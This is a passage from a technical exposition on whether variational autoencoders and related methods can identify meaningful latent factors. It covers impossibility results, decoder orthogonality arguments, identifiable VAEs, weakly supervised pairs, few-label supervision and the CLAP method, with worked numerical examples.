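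y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁) and y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

If X₁ is height and X₂ is weight, y₁ is the share of people who are no taller than a given person, and y₂ is the share of people of the same height who are no heavier. At every height, y₂ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so it is independent of y₁. One could also start with weight and then compare heights among people of the same weight. Suppose height and weight are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.6. A person of average weight who is one standard deviation taller than average gets the code (0.84, 0.23) if height comes first and (0.50, 0.89) if weight comes first. Each code consists of two independent variables and determines height and weight exactly.

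The first variable could also be a mixture of height and weight. Aapo Hyvärinen and colleagues conclude that any such transformation of the data could count as an independent component. In 1999, Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen extended the construction and proved that nonlinear ICA has infinitely many solutions unless the mixing function is restricted. In *Publications*, Hyvärinen describes the solution as "highly non-unique if the data has no temporal structure" and adds that the 1999 paper restored uniqueness by strongly restricting the nonlinearity.

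Hyvärinen and colleagues regard the 2019 theorem as a slight variation on Darmois's construction. The theorem adds complete mixing, since the maps of Locatello and colleagues make every new variable depend on every old one, whereas the first variable in Darmois's code depends on height alone. Darmois's construction is more general in that it also works when the original sources are dependent. Gresele and colleagues infer that replacing the VAE's independent prior with a correlated one would not make the factors identifiable either. The 2019 theorem covers only independent priors, although Locatello and colleagues expected it to extend to others.

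### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers arbitrary generators. It treats the decoder that first undoes f as no less plausible than the original, regardless of which one training would find. An *inductive bias* is an assumption, built into a model or its training, that favours some solutions over others. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement needs such a bias in the model to select a solution, and data whose structure fits the bias to make that solution the right one. They do not conclude that disentanglement is impossible in practice. The same paper tests existing methods by training more than 12,000 models.

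The position of a ball on a field illustrates why the data have to fit the bias. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) points out that either two coordinates, x and y, or a distance and an angle can describe this position. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, x and y are independent but its distance and angle from the centre are not, so a preference for independence favours x and y. On a circular field, the same preference would favour distance and angle.

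VAEs already have some inductive bias. The theorem shows that two models can give the pictures equal probability, but a VAE minimizes a loss that only bounds this probability, and its encoder sets a separate noise level for each latent variable. If the earlier heart has noise of 0.1 in position and 0.5 in size, the same uncertainty expressed in a and b has a correlation of −0.92 between the two variables, which a standard encoder cannot represent. The loss can therefore differ between two models that fit the data equally well. This makes room for arguments based on the decoder's geometry, such as Simon and colleagues' proof that factors become identifiable if they change the picture in orthogonal directions. But Buchholz and colleagues proved that the factors are still unidentifiable if the only requirement is that the mixing function preserves volume.

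Uniqueness can also come from the prior and the decoder together. In *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, Manring and Huang (2026) assume that the sources follow a distribution such as the Laplace, whose density is proportional to e^(−|s|) and has a kink at 0. They also assume that the decoder and its inverse are real analytic, meaning that they equal their Taylor series near every point. Networks with tanh or softplus activations meet this condition, but those with leaky ReLU do not. With two sources, the density has kinks along the lines s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 0. An analytic map that preserves the distribution can neither create nor remove kinks, so it must map this pair of lines onto itself. Manring and Huang prove that such a map can only reorder the sources, flip their signs or shift them. The map that goes through the Gaussian quantile function is not analytic because it has kinks of its own.

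This result does not help the standard VAE, since a Gaussian has no kinks and a rotation is analytic. It is also less secure in practice, because a smooth network can approximate a kinked map arbitrarily closely on a bounded region. Manring and Huang concede that some bounded sources, such as triangular ones, are therefore identifiable in theory but not in practice. Laplace sources may not entirely avoid this problem either, because a finite dataset covers only a bounded region, although Manring and Huang's simulations support their theorem.

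Another way to determine the concepts is to train the method on side information, such as labels or the order of frames in a video, as well as the pictures themselves.

### Two good models, two explanations

Suppose position and size are independent standard Gaussians and a classifier's score is the heart's size. One VAE has position and size as its latent variables. A second VAE fits the pictures equally well but has the two mixtures instead. An analyst who measures how much each concept contributes to the variance of the score gets 0% and 100% from the first model, but 50% each from the second. A third model, rotated by 30 degrees instead of 45, would give 25% and 75%. Testing the models on new pictures would not show which percentages to trust.

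Explanations that do not refer to individual latent variables can be more robust. An analyst might look for the smallest change to a heart's code that alters the classifier's decision and show the resulting picture. Rotation preserves distances between codes, so all three models would produce the same picture. With non-Gaussian priors, the maps generally change distances, so even this kind of explanation could differ between models.

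In practice, an analyst would probably reject the second model after moving one of its sliders and seeing the heart shift and grow at the same time. But that judgement relies on already knowing that position and size are separate properties. If the data are medical scans and nobody yet knows which properties matter, the analyst can't judge the model this way.

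## The case that the decoder's geometry fixes the concepts

A standard encoder sets a separate noise level for each latent variable and no correlations between them, so the covariance matrix of every posterior is diagonal. Designers chose this form because it simplifies computation. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius argued in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2019) that it also determines which way the latent axes point.

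Their argument concerns the decoder Jacobian, a matrix in which each column lists how fast every pixel changes as one latent variable changes. Two columns are orthogonal if their pixel-by-pixel products sum to zero. Rolínek and colleagues showed that diagonal posteriors push the columns towards orthogonality. If the true factors also change the picture in orthogonal directions, this pressure could be the inductive bias that the impossibility theorem requires.

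### A linear example

Suppose the data are Gaussian points in a plane, with variance 4 along one direction and 1 along the perpendicular direction, and a linear decoder assumes noise of variance 0.1. The decoders that make these data most probable differ only by a rotation of the latent axes. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2026) gives the exact posterior for each decoder. The posterior's precision matrix (the inverse of its covariance matrix) equals the data's covariance along the latent axes divided by the noise variance.

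If the latent axes line up with the two directions, the precision matrix has 4/0.1 = 40 and 1/0.1 = 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The encoder can match this posterior exactly.

Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes both diagonal entries to 25 and the other two to 15 (or −15, depending on the direction of the turn). The data are as probable as before, but the exact posterior now has a correlation that the encoder cannot represent. The best diagonal approximation has precision 25 for both latent variables, and its KL divergence from the exact posterior is

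½ ln[(25 × 25)/(40 × 10)] ≈ 0.22 nats.

The loss is therefore 0.22 nats higher for every data point, and training should favour the aligned axes.

If both variances were 1, the precision would be 10 in every direction. Rotating the latent axes would then leave the loss unchanged, so the VAE would have no preferred axes. When the variances are nearly equal, the loss depends only weakly on the rotation. With variances of 1.2 and 1, a 45-degree rotation raises it by 0.004 nats.

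Turning the latent axes slightly also raises the loss very little. With variances of 4 and 1, a 10-degree turn adds 0.03 nats, whereas capacity annealing on dSprites allowed a KL penalty of 25 nats. A training run that stops slightly above the lowest possible loss can therefore have noticeably mixed latent variables.

The preferred axes in this example are the principal components of the data. They match the factors only if the factors happen to act along the directions of greatest and least variance.

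### Nonlinear decoders

Over a small enough region, a smooth decoder is approximately linear. Rolínek and colleagues apply the same reasoning around each picture:

1. The encoder's noise adds to the reconstruction error. A latent variable with noise σ and a Jacobian column of length c contributes about σ²c².
2. For a given KL penalty, the product of the noise levels is roughly fixed. The encoder does best by giving latent variables with long columns less noise. The error that remains depends on the product of the column lengths.
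3. Rotating the latent axes changes the column lengths but not the volume that the columns span. For a fixed volume, the product of the lengths is smallest when the columns are orthogonal.

In one of their examples, a decoder maps (x, y) to (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y), so x affects the output far more than y does. On a common scale, the smallest error from noise is 24.5. Rotating the latent axes by 45 degrees raises it to 52.4.

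The argument assumes that each latent variable either has little noise or has collapsed. When Rolínek and colleagues used this assumption to simplify the KL penalty, the simplified penalty stayed within 3% of the true one for at least 90% of training on every dataset they tried.

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, derived a more general formula. For Gaussian pixels with noise variance 1, it is approximately

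posterior precision = I + JᵀJ/β,

where J is the decoder Jacobian and I is the identity matrix. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ measure how much the columns overlap, so a diagonal posterior favours a decoder whose columns do not overlap. When Kumar and Poole allowed correlations only within blocks of two or three latent variables, JᵀJ often developed the same blocks on handwritten digits. This supports the idea that the shape of the posterior influences the decoder.

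They also worked out that, with a diagonal Gaussian posterior, the rotation in the impossibility proof leaves the loss unchanged only when the latent variables it mixes have equal posterior variances. They tested this on two-dimensional data generated by a decoder with columns of length 2 and 1. As runs came closer to the best achievable loss, the angle between the learned and true axes settled on a single value, up to reordering and reflection.

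### Independent mechanism analysis

Gresele and colleagues arrived at orthogonality by asking which generators are plausible. Their principle, independent mechanism analysis, is that the factors influence the data in ways that are not tuned to one another. At a party, for example, each speaker's position affects the recordings, but speakers do not normally choose their positions to suit the microphones or each other. Gresele and colleagues express this as orthogonal columns in the generator's Jacobian. They justify this by noting that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. For 4,096 pixels, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64.

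They measure violations with a contrast:

contrast = Σᵢ ln(length of column i) − ln|det J|.

The contrast is zero when the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise. Gresele and colleagues proved that Darmois's construction always gives a positive contrast when the observed variables are dependent. In the earlier height and weight example, where the correlation is 0.6, the contrast is 0.15 nats whichever variable comes first. The sum and difference of standardized height and weight are also independent, and their contrast is 0. The contrast therefore favours the sum and difference, although people would probably rather talk about height and weight.

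The other common counterexample uses the Gaussian quantile function to make the factors Gaussian, rotates them, and then maps them back to their original distributions. Gresele and colleagues could rule it out only for true generators that preserve angles, and only if the rotation mixes at least one non-Gaussian factor with others.

In *Embrace the Gap*, Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022) connected this principle to VAEs by proving that, as the decoder's assumed noise shrinks, the VAE loss approaches the negative log probability of the data plus the contrast. In the linear example with a noise variance of 0.1, the contrast of the turned decoder is 0.25 nats, close to the 0.22 nats that turning the decoder adds to the loss. The two become equal as the noise goes to zero. The proof assumes as many latent variables as data dimensions and an encoder flexible enough to be optimal for every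 input, conditions far from how people use VAEs on pictures. In *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*, Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023) extended the principle, but not this proof about VAEs, to data with more dimensions than latent variables.

None of this proves that orthogonality and independence together leave only one solution. Buchholz and colleagues proved uniqueness, with some exceptions such as Gaussian factors, for generators that preserve all angles. For generators whose Jacobians only have orthogonal columns, they proved only that a generator known near the limits of the factors' range cannot be gradually deformed elsewhere into another such generator of the same data. A very different solution could still exist, although they conjecture that typical cases have none.

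They also found exceptions. In a round Gaussian cloud of points, the two coordinates are independent, and so are the distance and angle from the centre. Both descriptions have orthogonal columns, so no method based only on independence and orthogonality can choose between them. Excluding Gaussian factors does not remove the problem, since an orthogonal generator can turn uniform factors into Gaussian data.

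### Allen's two conditions

Allen starts from a formal definition. A decoder is disentangled if the density of the pictures it produces splits into independent one-dimensional parts, each controlled by a single latent variable. He proves that this is equivalent to two conditions on the Jacobian, which must hold almost everywhere:

- **C1:** the columns are orthogonal. (Allen states this in terms of the Jacobian's singular vectors.)
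- **C2:** the length of each column depends only on its own latent variable.

The proof rests on how a decoder stretches probability. Under C1, the density at the picture decoded from z is

∏ᵢ pᵢ(zᵢ)/sᵢ(z),

where pᵢ is the prior for latent variable i and sᵢ is the length of its column. If sᵢ also depends on another latent variable, part i of the density changes whenever that other variable does, so the parts are not independent.

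C2 is strict enough to rule out a decoder that most people would call disentangled. Moving a heart by one pixel changes the pixels along its outline, and a larger heart has a longer outline, so the column for position is longer when the heart is larger. A decoder with one latent variable for position and another for size therefore violates C2 and is not disentangled by Allen's definition.

Allen also proves that the latent variables are identifiable up to order and sign, even with a Gaussian prior. The theorem assumes that the true generator and the learned decoder both satisfy C1 and C2, that they produce the same density of pictures, and that the curvature of the log density differs between directions. This last assumption corresponds to the unequal variances in the linear example.

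This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because Allen defines the right answer differently. Locatello and colleagues wanted to recover the factors someone used to make the pictures. Allen argues that if two sets of factors produce the same distribution, failing to tell them apart is not an error. In the example of the artist with two sets of dials, the method should return the same latent variables for both collections. This would make explanations reproducible across training runs, but the concepts might not be the ones people have in mind.

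### Identifiability without independent factors

Simon and colleagues dropped C2 and, in one of their two theorems, independence as well. Both theorems make these assumptions about the generator:

- *Orthogonal influence.* The columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal at every point.
- *No purely joint variation.* At any given picture, an orthogonal matrix R relates the column directions of two models that produce the same data. If R stays the same when each factor varies alone, it must also stay the same when several vary together.
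- *Smoothness.* The generator is invertible and equals its Taylor series near every point. It must also remain well behaved at the extremes of each factor's range, which excludes data that extend to infinity, such as the Gaussian points in the linear example.

Identifiability then requires one further assumption about the factors. The first theorem assumes that they are independent and that at most one is Gaussian. The second allows dependent factors, but each must have a bounded range and every combination of values must be possible. Altitude and temperature can meet the last requirement even though they are correlated, because a heated room can be at high altitude. If one factor determined another, some combinations would never occur and the theorem would not apply. Under either theorem, the factors are identifiable up to order and a separate rescaling of each.

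The proof rescales every factor to run from 0 to 1, so the combinations fill a cube. A smooth map between two such cubes takes faces to faces, so along each edge R can only reorder and flip directions. At a corner, R therefore stays constant when any single factor varies. The assumption about joint variation extends this to all changes in several factors at once, and smoothness then makes R constant throughout the cube.

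The argument depends heavily on the assumption about joint variation. Without it, R could in principle turn only in the interior. For example, on a square with coordinates u and v, it could turn by an angle proportional to uv(1 − u)(1 − v), which is 0 along every edge. Buchholz and colleagues left open a question close to whether two orthogonal generators of the same data can differ in this way. Simon and colleagues assume they cannot. They defend this by arguing that every mechanism should belong to an individual factor, which rules out an effect that belongs only to several factors jointly.

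They tested the theory with normalizing flows, invertible neural networks that compute the exact probability of each data point. They trained 720 flows on artificial data with 3, 6 or 9 factors, half of them with a penalty on the contrast. All the flows fitted the data about equally well. Those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often came close to perfect recovery, even when the factors were dependent. These results support the theorems, but they do not show whether real pictures meet the assumptions, because the artificial data were built to have orthogonal influence.

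### Whether the prior or the posterior separates the factors

Simon and colleagues conclude that a factorized prior is not enough to explain disentanglement in VAEs, and that the diagonal posterior is also needed. The standard explanation is that the prior's independent latent variables favour a low total correlation. But ordinary normalizing flows have the same kind of prior, and Simon and colleagues show that their loss can be rewritten to contain the same total correlation term as the VAE's, yet flows do not generally disentangle.

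Flows and VAEs also differ in other ways. For example, a flow does not compress, because it has as many latent variables as data dimensions. Changing only the posterior of a VAE is therefore a better test. Rolínek and colleagues replaced the diagonal posterior with a Gaussian that allows correlations, and used a version of the mutual information gap adapted to continuous factors. Simon and colleagues replaced the posterior with a flow and used the usual mutual information gap. One of the artificial datasets places a flat square in three dimensions, and the other places a curved square in six dimensions.

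| Experiment | Data | Diagonal posterior | Flexible posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolínek and colleagues | dSprites | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Rolínek and colleagues | flat square | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Rolínek and colleagues | curved square | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Simon and colleagues | dSprites | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Simon and colleagues | Shapes3D | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The diagonal posterior scored higher every time. This is hard to explain if the prior alone produces the disentanglement, because independence would then matter most, and a flexible posterior should not reduce it. Simon and colleagues point out that a flexible posterior should even help, since it can match the prior better. The comparison is not perfectly clean, though, because a flexible posterior could also change how much information the code carries.

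Allen repeated the comparison on dSprites with ten latent variables, five runs per setting and a range of values for β. The mutual information gap and the orthogonality of the columns broadly rose with β when the posteriors were diagonal, but there was no clear trend with full posteriors. Allen attributes the rise to a higher β widening the posteriors, so that the pressure towards C1 and C2 covers more of the latent space. He also found that lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training gave both sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement.

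The prior probably still contributes. On Shapes3D, Simon and colleagues found average DCI disentanglement scores of 0.68 for FactorVAE and 0.65 for β-TCVAE, which both put extra weight on total correlation, compared with 0.53 for β-VAE. This evidence is weaker, because the β-VAE scores had a standard deviation of 0.30 across ten runs. But a contribution from the prior would fit their theory, which requires a condition on the whole range of factor values as well as orthogonality at each point.

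### Which factors change pixels in orthogonal directions

A white bar on a black line shows why both conditions are needed. Moving the bar to the right darkens its left end and brightens its right end. Widening it about its centre brightens both ends, so the products at the two ends cancel, and the columns for centre and width are orthogonal. If the bar widens from a fixed left end, only the right end changes, so nothing cancels and the columns for left-end position and width are not orthogonal.

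But the positions of the two ends are also orthogonal to each other, because they change different pixels. Orthogonality alone therefore cannot determine whether the concepts are "centre and width" or "left end and right end". The data can determine this if every combination of centre and width within fixed ranges occurs, because the possible pairs of end positions then do not fill a rectangle.

Some factors in the standard datasets fit the theory well. In Shapes3D, floor colour and wall colour change different pixels, so they are orthogonal. But in dSprites, even horizontal and vertical position may not be orthogonal. If a long ellipse slopes up to the right, moving it right brightens its lower-right edge and darkens its upper-left edge, while moving it up does the opposite, so the two columns overlap strongly. An ellipse with the opposite slope gives an overlap of the opposite sign, so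 the overlaps cancel over the whole dataset but not in individual pictures.

In photographs of faces, brighter lighting and a lighter skin tone both brighten the face. Suppose the face fills half the picture, lighting brightens every pixel equally, and skin tone brightens only the face. The angle between the two columns is then 45 degrees, not 90. A VAE that satisfied the orthogonality condition perfectly could instead use the brightness of the face and the brightness of the background, which are orthogonal, as its concepts. An analyst who wanted to know whether a classifier responds to skin tone or to lighting would then find neither among the latent variables.

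Orthogonality also depends on how the data are measured. If the pixels at the bar's right end registered changes twice as strongly as those at the left, centre and width would no longer be orthogonal, even though the bar would be the same.

Simon and colleagues make orthogonal influence part of the definition of a concept, rather than a property to check in each dataset. This makes the theory consistent but leaves open whether people's own concepts qualify. For pictures in which both lighting and skin tone vary, the definition would exclude at least one of these two as a concept.

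### What a Gaussian prior allows

The first theorem of Simon and colleagues allows at most one Gaussian factor. Taken literally, this excludes every standard VAE with more than one latent variable, because the prior makes all of them Gaussian. But replacing each variable with its quantile makes them all uniform without changing the pictures or the orthogonality of the columns, and this rescaling makes no difference under the theorem. In their experiments with independent factors, flows with a Gaussian prior still recovered uniform factors.

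The difficulty arises when a rotation of the Gaussian latent variables keeps the columns orthogonal. Apart from swaps and sign changes, this happens only if the rotation mixes columns that have equal lengths at every point. This is possible in the linear example with equal variances but not in the one with variances of 4 and 1.

This could explain why Higgins and colleagues found separate latent variables for horizontal and vertical position, even though the two factors need equal precision. Suppose a round dot's positions fill a square evenly. The decoder has to stretch each Gaussian latent variable unevenly to produce these positions, so a small change in a variable moves the dot furthest when that variable is near 0. Where one variable is 0 and the other is 1, the squared lengths of their Jacobian columns differ by a factor of about 2.7. If the noise is small, rotating the axes by 45 degrees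 raises the loss at that point by about 0.12 nats. The aligned axes therefore have a lower loss, even though moving the dot by one pixel changes the picture equally in both directions. If the positions followed a round Gaussian distribution instead, the columns could have equal lengths everywhere, and rotating the axes would not change the loss.

### Conditions that hold only on average

The formula of Kumar and Poole is an approximation. Allen uses an exact version for Gaussian pixels with noise variance η²:

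posterior precision = I + (1/βη²) × average of [JᵀJ − curvature term].

The average runs over codes drawn from the posterior, and the curvature term depends on the reconstruction error and on how the decoder bends. A diagonal posterior encourages this average to be diagonal, which is weaker than C1. For example, the columns of J could overlap by +5 at half of the codes and by −5 at the other half, so that the overlaps average to zero. The curvature term could also cancel an overlap in JᵀJ.

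Allen proves that C1 holds near an encoded picture if JᵀJ and the curvature term are each diagonal at every nearby code, and that C2 then holds to a first approximation. The loss does not guarantee that both are diagonal. In his dSprites models, JᵀJ was closer to diagonal than the curvature term. He suggests that these departures from diagonality may explain why VAEs disentangle inconsistently. Kumar and Poole name other possible reasons, including runs that stop at different losses, limited data, and scores that change under harmless rescaling.

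Rolínek and colleagues measured how far trained decoders are from orthogonality on a scale where 0 is perfect. On dSprites, random decoders averaged 1.86, β-VAEs with full posteriors 1.73, plain VAEs 1.08 and β-VAEs with diagonal posteriors 0.76. On handwritten digits, the plain VAE still scored 1.59, compared with 2.11 for random decoders. The diagonal posterior clearly brings decoders closer to orthogonality, but even on simple pictures they remain well short of the orthogonality that the theorems assume. Across repeated runs of the same β-VAE on dSprites, those with decoders closer to orthogonality tended to have higher disentanglement scores.

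## The case for adding labels or other side information

The impossibility theorem applies to methods that use only the pictures. Many datasets also include side information, such as class labels or the time at which a camera took each picture. Some contain related pictures, such as neighbouring frames of a video, and people can often label a few examples by hand. Two codes that fit the pictures equally well may differ in how well they fit this side information, so a method can use it during training to choose between them.

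### The identifiable VAE

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, replaced the VAE's fixed prior with one that depends on a second observed variable, u, such as a class or a time. For any given u the latent variables are still independent, but their distributions can change with u. The encoder receives u along with the picture, and the loss becomes

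reconstruction error + KL(posterior given x and u ‖ prior given u).

The model learns the prior for each u during training.

Suppose the hearts come in two batches. In batch 1, position h and size s are independent standard Gaussians. In batch 2, h has variance 4 and s still has variance 1. The mixed code, a and b, is as good as the separated one in batch 1, but in batch 2 a and b have a correlation of 0.6, which a prior with independent latent variables cannot match. The maps in the impossibility theorem only have to preserve one distribution, whereas here a single map would have to keep the latent variables independent in both batches.

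A shift in the average is not enough. If the hearts in batch 2 were simply 3 units further right, a and b would each shift by 2.12 but remain independent with variance 1. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that some linear mixing is always possible when the latent variables are Gaussian and only their means depend on u.

Their main theorem specifies how much the prior must vary with u. Let n be the number of latent variables and k the number of parameters of each one's distribution that can vary with u. For a Gaussian, k is 1 if only the variance changes and 2 if the mean changes too. The theorem requires nk + 1 values of u for which the parameter differences between one value and each of the others form nk linearly independent vectors. Ten Gaussian latent variables with changing means and variances therefore need at least 21 values of u. If u always rescales every variance by the same factor,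 no number of values is enough.

One of their examples shows why this works for almost any decoder. Two latent variables have mean 0 and variances u and u², and u takes the values 1, 2 and 3. Write p(x|u) for the density of pictures at a given u. The decoder stretches this density in the same way at every u, so the stretching cancels in a ratio:

ln [p(x|2)/p(x|1)] = z₁²/4 + 3z₂²/8 + constant

ln [p(x|3)/p(x|1)] = z₁²/3 + 4z₂²/9 + constant.

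The left-hand sides depend only on the data, so they are the same for every model that fits the data. Solving the two equations shows that each squared latent variable in one model is a linear mixture of the squared latent variables in any other, plus a constant.

To rule out the mixture, let w₁ and w₂ be the other model's latent variables, and suppose z₁² = Aw₁² + Bw₂² + C. Where z₁ = 0, the left side is at its minimum, so the right side must be flat there. If A and B were both non-zero, it would be flat only at the single point w₁ = w₂ = 0. But z₁ is 0 along a whole line, so A or B must be 0, and z₁ depends on only one of the other model's variables. The two models therefore agree up to order, scale and sign. For other distributions, each recovered latent variable can also differ from the true one by its own nonlinear rescaling.

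This argument requires a smooth decoder that never maps two codes to the same picture, but the columns of the decoder's Jacobian don't have to be orthogonal. Instead, the side information u must affect every factor, and the factors must be independent at each value of u. If u changes the spread of sizes but leaves the two position coordinates as a round Gaussian, a model can still mix horizontal and vertical position. After publication, Khemakhem and colleagues found an error in their proof for discrete data and withdrew that part, so the theorem doesn't cover the black-and-white pixels of dSprites. Their experiments still suggest that the factors can be recovered in such cases.

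The method was tested on artificial time series made by mixing five latent variables with a neural network. Each series had 40 segments of 1,000 samples. With the segment number as the side information u, the average correlation between recovered and true variables was above 0.95. A plain VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the variables. The data easily met the theorem's conditions, because the theorem needs at most 11 segments here and the variances were set randomly in each segment. It is harder to know whether the distribution of the factors varies in enough different ways across a hospital's disease labels or a camera's timestamps.

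### Pairs of pictures that share most factors

Some side information takes no extra work to collect. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) gives the example of a stereo camera, whose two pictures differ in viewpoint even if nobody has measured the angle. The paper also points out that, in general, a model is not guaranteed to separate all the factors. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, found conditions under which pairs do provide a guarantee.

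In this setting, the two pictures in a pair share all their factors except k, which are chosen at random and redrawn. The method is given k but not which factors changed. If two hearts differ only in size, one latent variable changes between them in the separated code, whereas both a and b change in the mixed code. Knowing that k = 1 is enough to reject the mixed code, even without knowing that size was the factor that changed.

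The proof identifies individual factors by comparing groups of pairs that share different factors. If some pairs share position and size while others share size and rotation, size is the only factor shared in both groups, so it must have its own latent variable. The theorem assumes independent factors with continuous distributions, a smooth and invertible generator, unlimited data, and a known k that is the same for every pair. It also requires that, for each factor, some two groups have only that factor in common. Taken literally, this excludes the case of five factors with one change per pair, because any two groups then have at least three factors in common. The same reasoning would cover this case if more than two groups were compared at a time.

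In practice k is unknown and varies, so Locatello and colleagues use an adaptive method:

1. The encoder produces a posterior for each picture in the pair.
2. For every latent variable, the method computes the KL divergence between the two posteriors.
3. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest of these divergences.
4. It treats the latent variables below the threshold as shared, and replaces their two posteriors with an average.
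5. The decoder reconstructs both pictures, and training lowers the β-VAE loss for each.

If the divergences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 6.0, the threshold is 3.05 and only the last latent variable counts as changed. After the averaging, only that variable can encode the difference between the pictures.

Locatello and colleagues compared 6,000 models trained on pairs of pictures with 9,000 trained on single pictures, using dSprites, Cars3D, Shapes3D, MPI3D and SmallNORB (photographs of toys). The adaptive models had consistently higher DCI disentanglement. They remained competitive even when the researchers used full factor labels to pick the best of the models trained on single pictures. Adaptive models with lower reconstruction loss on pairs also tended to be better disentangled, so the researchers could choose among them without labels.

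With pairs, a weight of β = 1 worked best in most cases, so the heavy penalty of β-VAE was mostly unnecessary. This suggests that the pairs, rather than a tighter limit on information, produced most of the improvement.

The method did better when fewer factors changed. Specifying which factor had changed generally improved an older, non-adaptive method's results on MPI3D when no other factor had changed. When others had changed too, this incomplete information made the results worse.

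All these pairs came from datasets with known factors, where the researchers could redraw any factor independently of the rest. In natural pairs, factors may change together. For example, if every car in a video gets larger as it moves down the picture, no pair shows size changing without vertical position, and a latent variable that combines the two fits the video as well as two separate variables would.

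### A few labelled pictures

The most direct option is to label the factors in a small part of the data. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) trained more than 52,000 models to find out how few labels are enough, using 100 or 1,000 labelled pictures from each of dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D. A hundred pictures are about 0.01% of dSprites.

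One way to use the labels is to train many VAEs without them and then keep the model with the best disentanglement score on the labelled pictures. Even with 100 pictures, the mutual information gap and DCI disentanglement ranked models in much the same order as they did with 10,000.

The other way is to use the labels in training, which gives a supervised VAE. If there are d factors, each of the first d latent variables gets one factor as its target. With the factor's value v rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the encoder's mean μ for that latent variable, the extra loss is

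−v ln σ(μ) − (1 − v) ln(1 − σ(μ)), where σ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)).

For a heart whose size is 0.8 on this scale, the extra loss is lowest when σ(μ) = 0.8, or μ = 1.39. The labelled pictures therefore determine which latent variable represents size and which direction means "larger". The unlabelled pictures contribute only to the usual VAE loss. Earlier supervised VAEs generally used labels for only some factors and left the rest mixed together in the remaining latent variables.

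Locatello and colleagues compared the two uses by picking a dataset and a disentanglement score at random and checking which approach produced the best model. With 100 labelled pictures, training on the labels won 70.5% of the time. They also tried three kinds of poor labels:

| Labels (100 pictures) | Share of trials won by training on the labels |
|---|---|
| exact | 70.5% |
| rounded to at most five values | 64.8% |
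| 10% chance that each label is random | 67.5% |
| only two of the factors | 50.0% |

The share rose to 62.6% when two factors were labelled in 1,000 pictures. Locatello and colleagues recommend labelling many factors roughly rather than a few precisely.

In their experiments, an ordinary encoder trained on the labelled pictures alone, without a decoder or a KL penalty, produced less disentangled codes than models that also used the unlabelled pictures. This comparison matters most for the value of VAEs because it shows that they add something the labels cannot provide on their own.

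### Accurate predictions do not fix the concepts

Class labels are far more common than factor labels, but without further assumptions, training a classifier on the latent variables is not enough to make them meaningful. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows why. A typical classifier has an encoder, which produces a code, and a head, which turns the code into a prediction. Sevetlidis proves that the predictions determine a property of the code only if every permitted encoder-head pair that makes those predictions produces a code with that property.

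A classifier that outputs "large" when s is above 0 can be built in more than one way. One model can have h and s as its code and a head that uses only s. Another can have a and b as its code and a head that computes (a − b)/√2. Both give the same answer for every heart, so class labels cannot distinguish them, however many there are. Sevetlidis's construction adds arbitrary information to the code, which the head does not use. The predictions stay the same, although the code might now contain the background.

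Sevetlidis also compared models on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pictured against land or water backgrounds. Models trained under different constraints reached similar accuracy with different representations, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a model's concepts are the right ones. Class labels have to enter training in some way other than as prediction targets, as in the identifiable VAE, where the prior depends on them.

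### CLAP: concepts from class labels alone

CLAP (concept learning and prediction) uses class labels in both ways. Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues introduced it in *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (2022), designing it for situations like a hospital that has X-rays and diagnoses but no list of relevant features. They assume that a disease changes certain core factors, such as the shape of the lungs, while style factors, such as the type of scanner, do not depend on it. The core factors must be independent Gaussians among patients with the same diagnosis.

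When Taeb and colleagues trained a VAE with only a classifier attached, its predictions on MPI3D were accurate, but varying one latent variable changed several true factors together. This is the ambiguity that Sevetlidis describes. An identifiable VAE would avoid it, but its encoder needs the diagnosis as an input, so it can't be used to predict a new patient's diagnosis.

CLAP trains two encoders with one decoder. One encoder receives the picture and the label, and its prior depends on the label. The other receives only the picture and feeds a simple classifier. Because they share a decoder, both encoders have to use nearly the same code. A sparsity penalty removes latent variables that the model does not need. After training, users keep only the encoder that works without the label. In the experiments the classifier is linear, so each concept's contribution to a prediction is its value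 multiplied by a weight.

Taeb and colleagues state that with unlimited, noise-free data, CLAP recovers the core factors up to order and scale and predicts as well as possible. Their theorem assumes that a simple classifier is good enough, that the decoder is continuous and one-to-one, and that the model has at least as many latent variables as factors. The labels must also change the variances of the core factors by different ratios. In the simplest version of this condition, two label values are enough.

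That last condition is too weak. The proof relies on the false claim that every continuous one-to-one map from Gaussians to Gaussians is linear. Rotating each point of a round Gaussian cloud about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre is a nonlinear map that leaves the distribution unchanged. With two label values, a similar map can preserve both Gaussians by sliding points along the curves on which the ratio of the two densities is constant. More label values can rule out such maps, which is why the identifiable VAE needs nk + 1 of them. Taeb and colleagues' own experiments are consistent with this, since recovery got worse when only one label was available.

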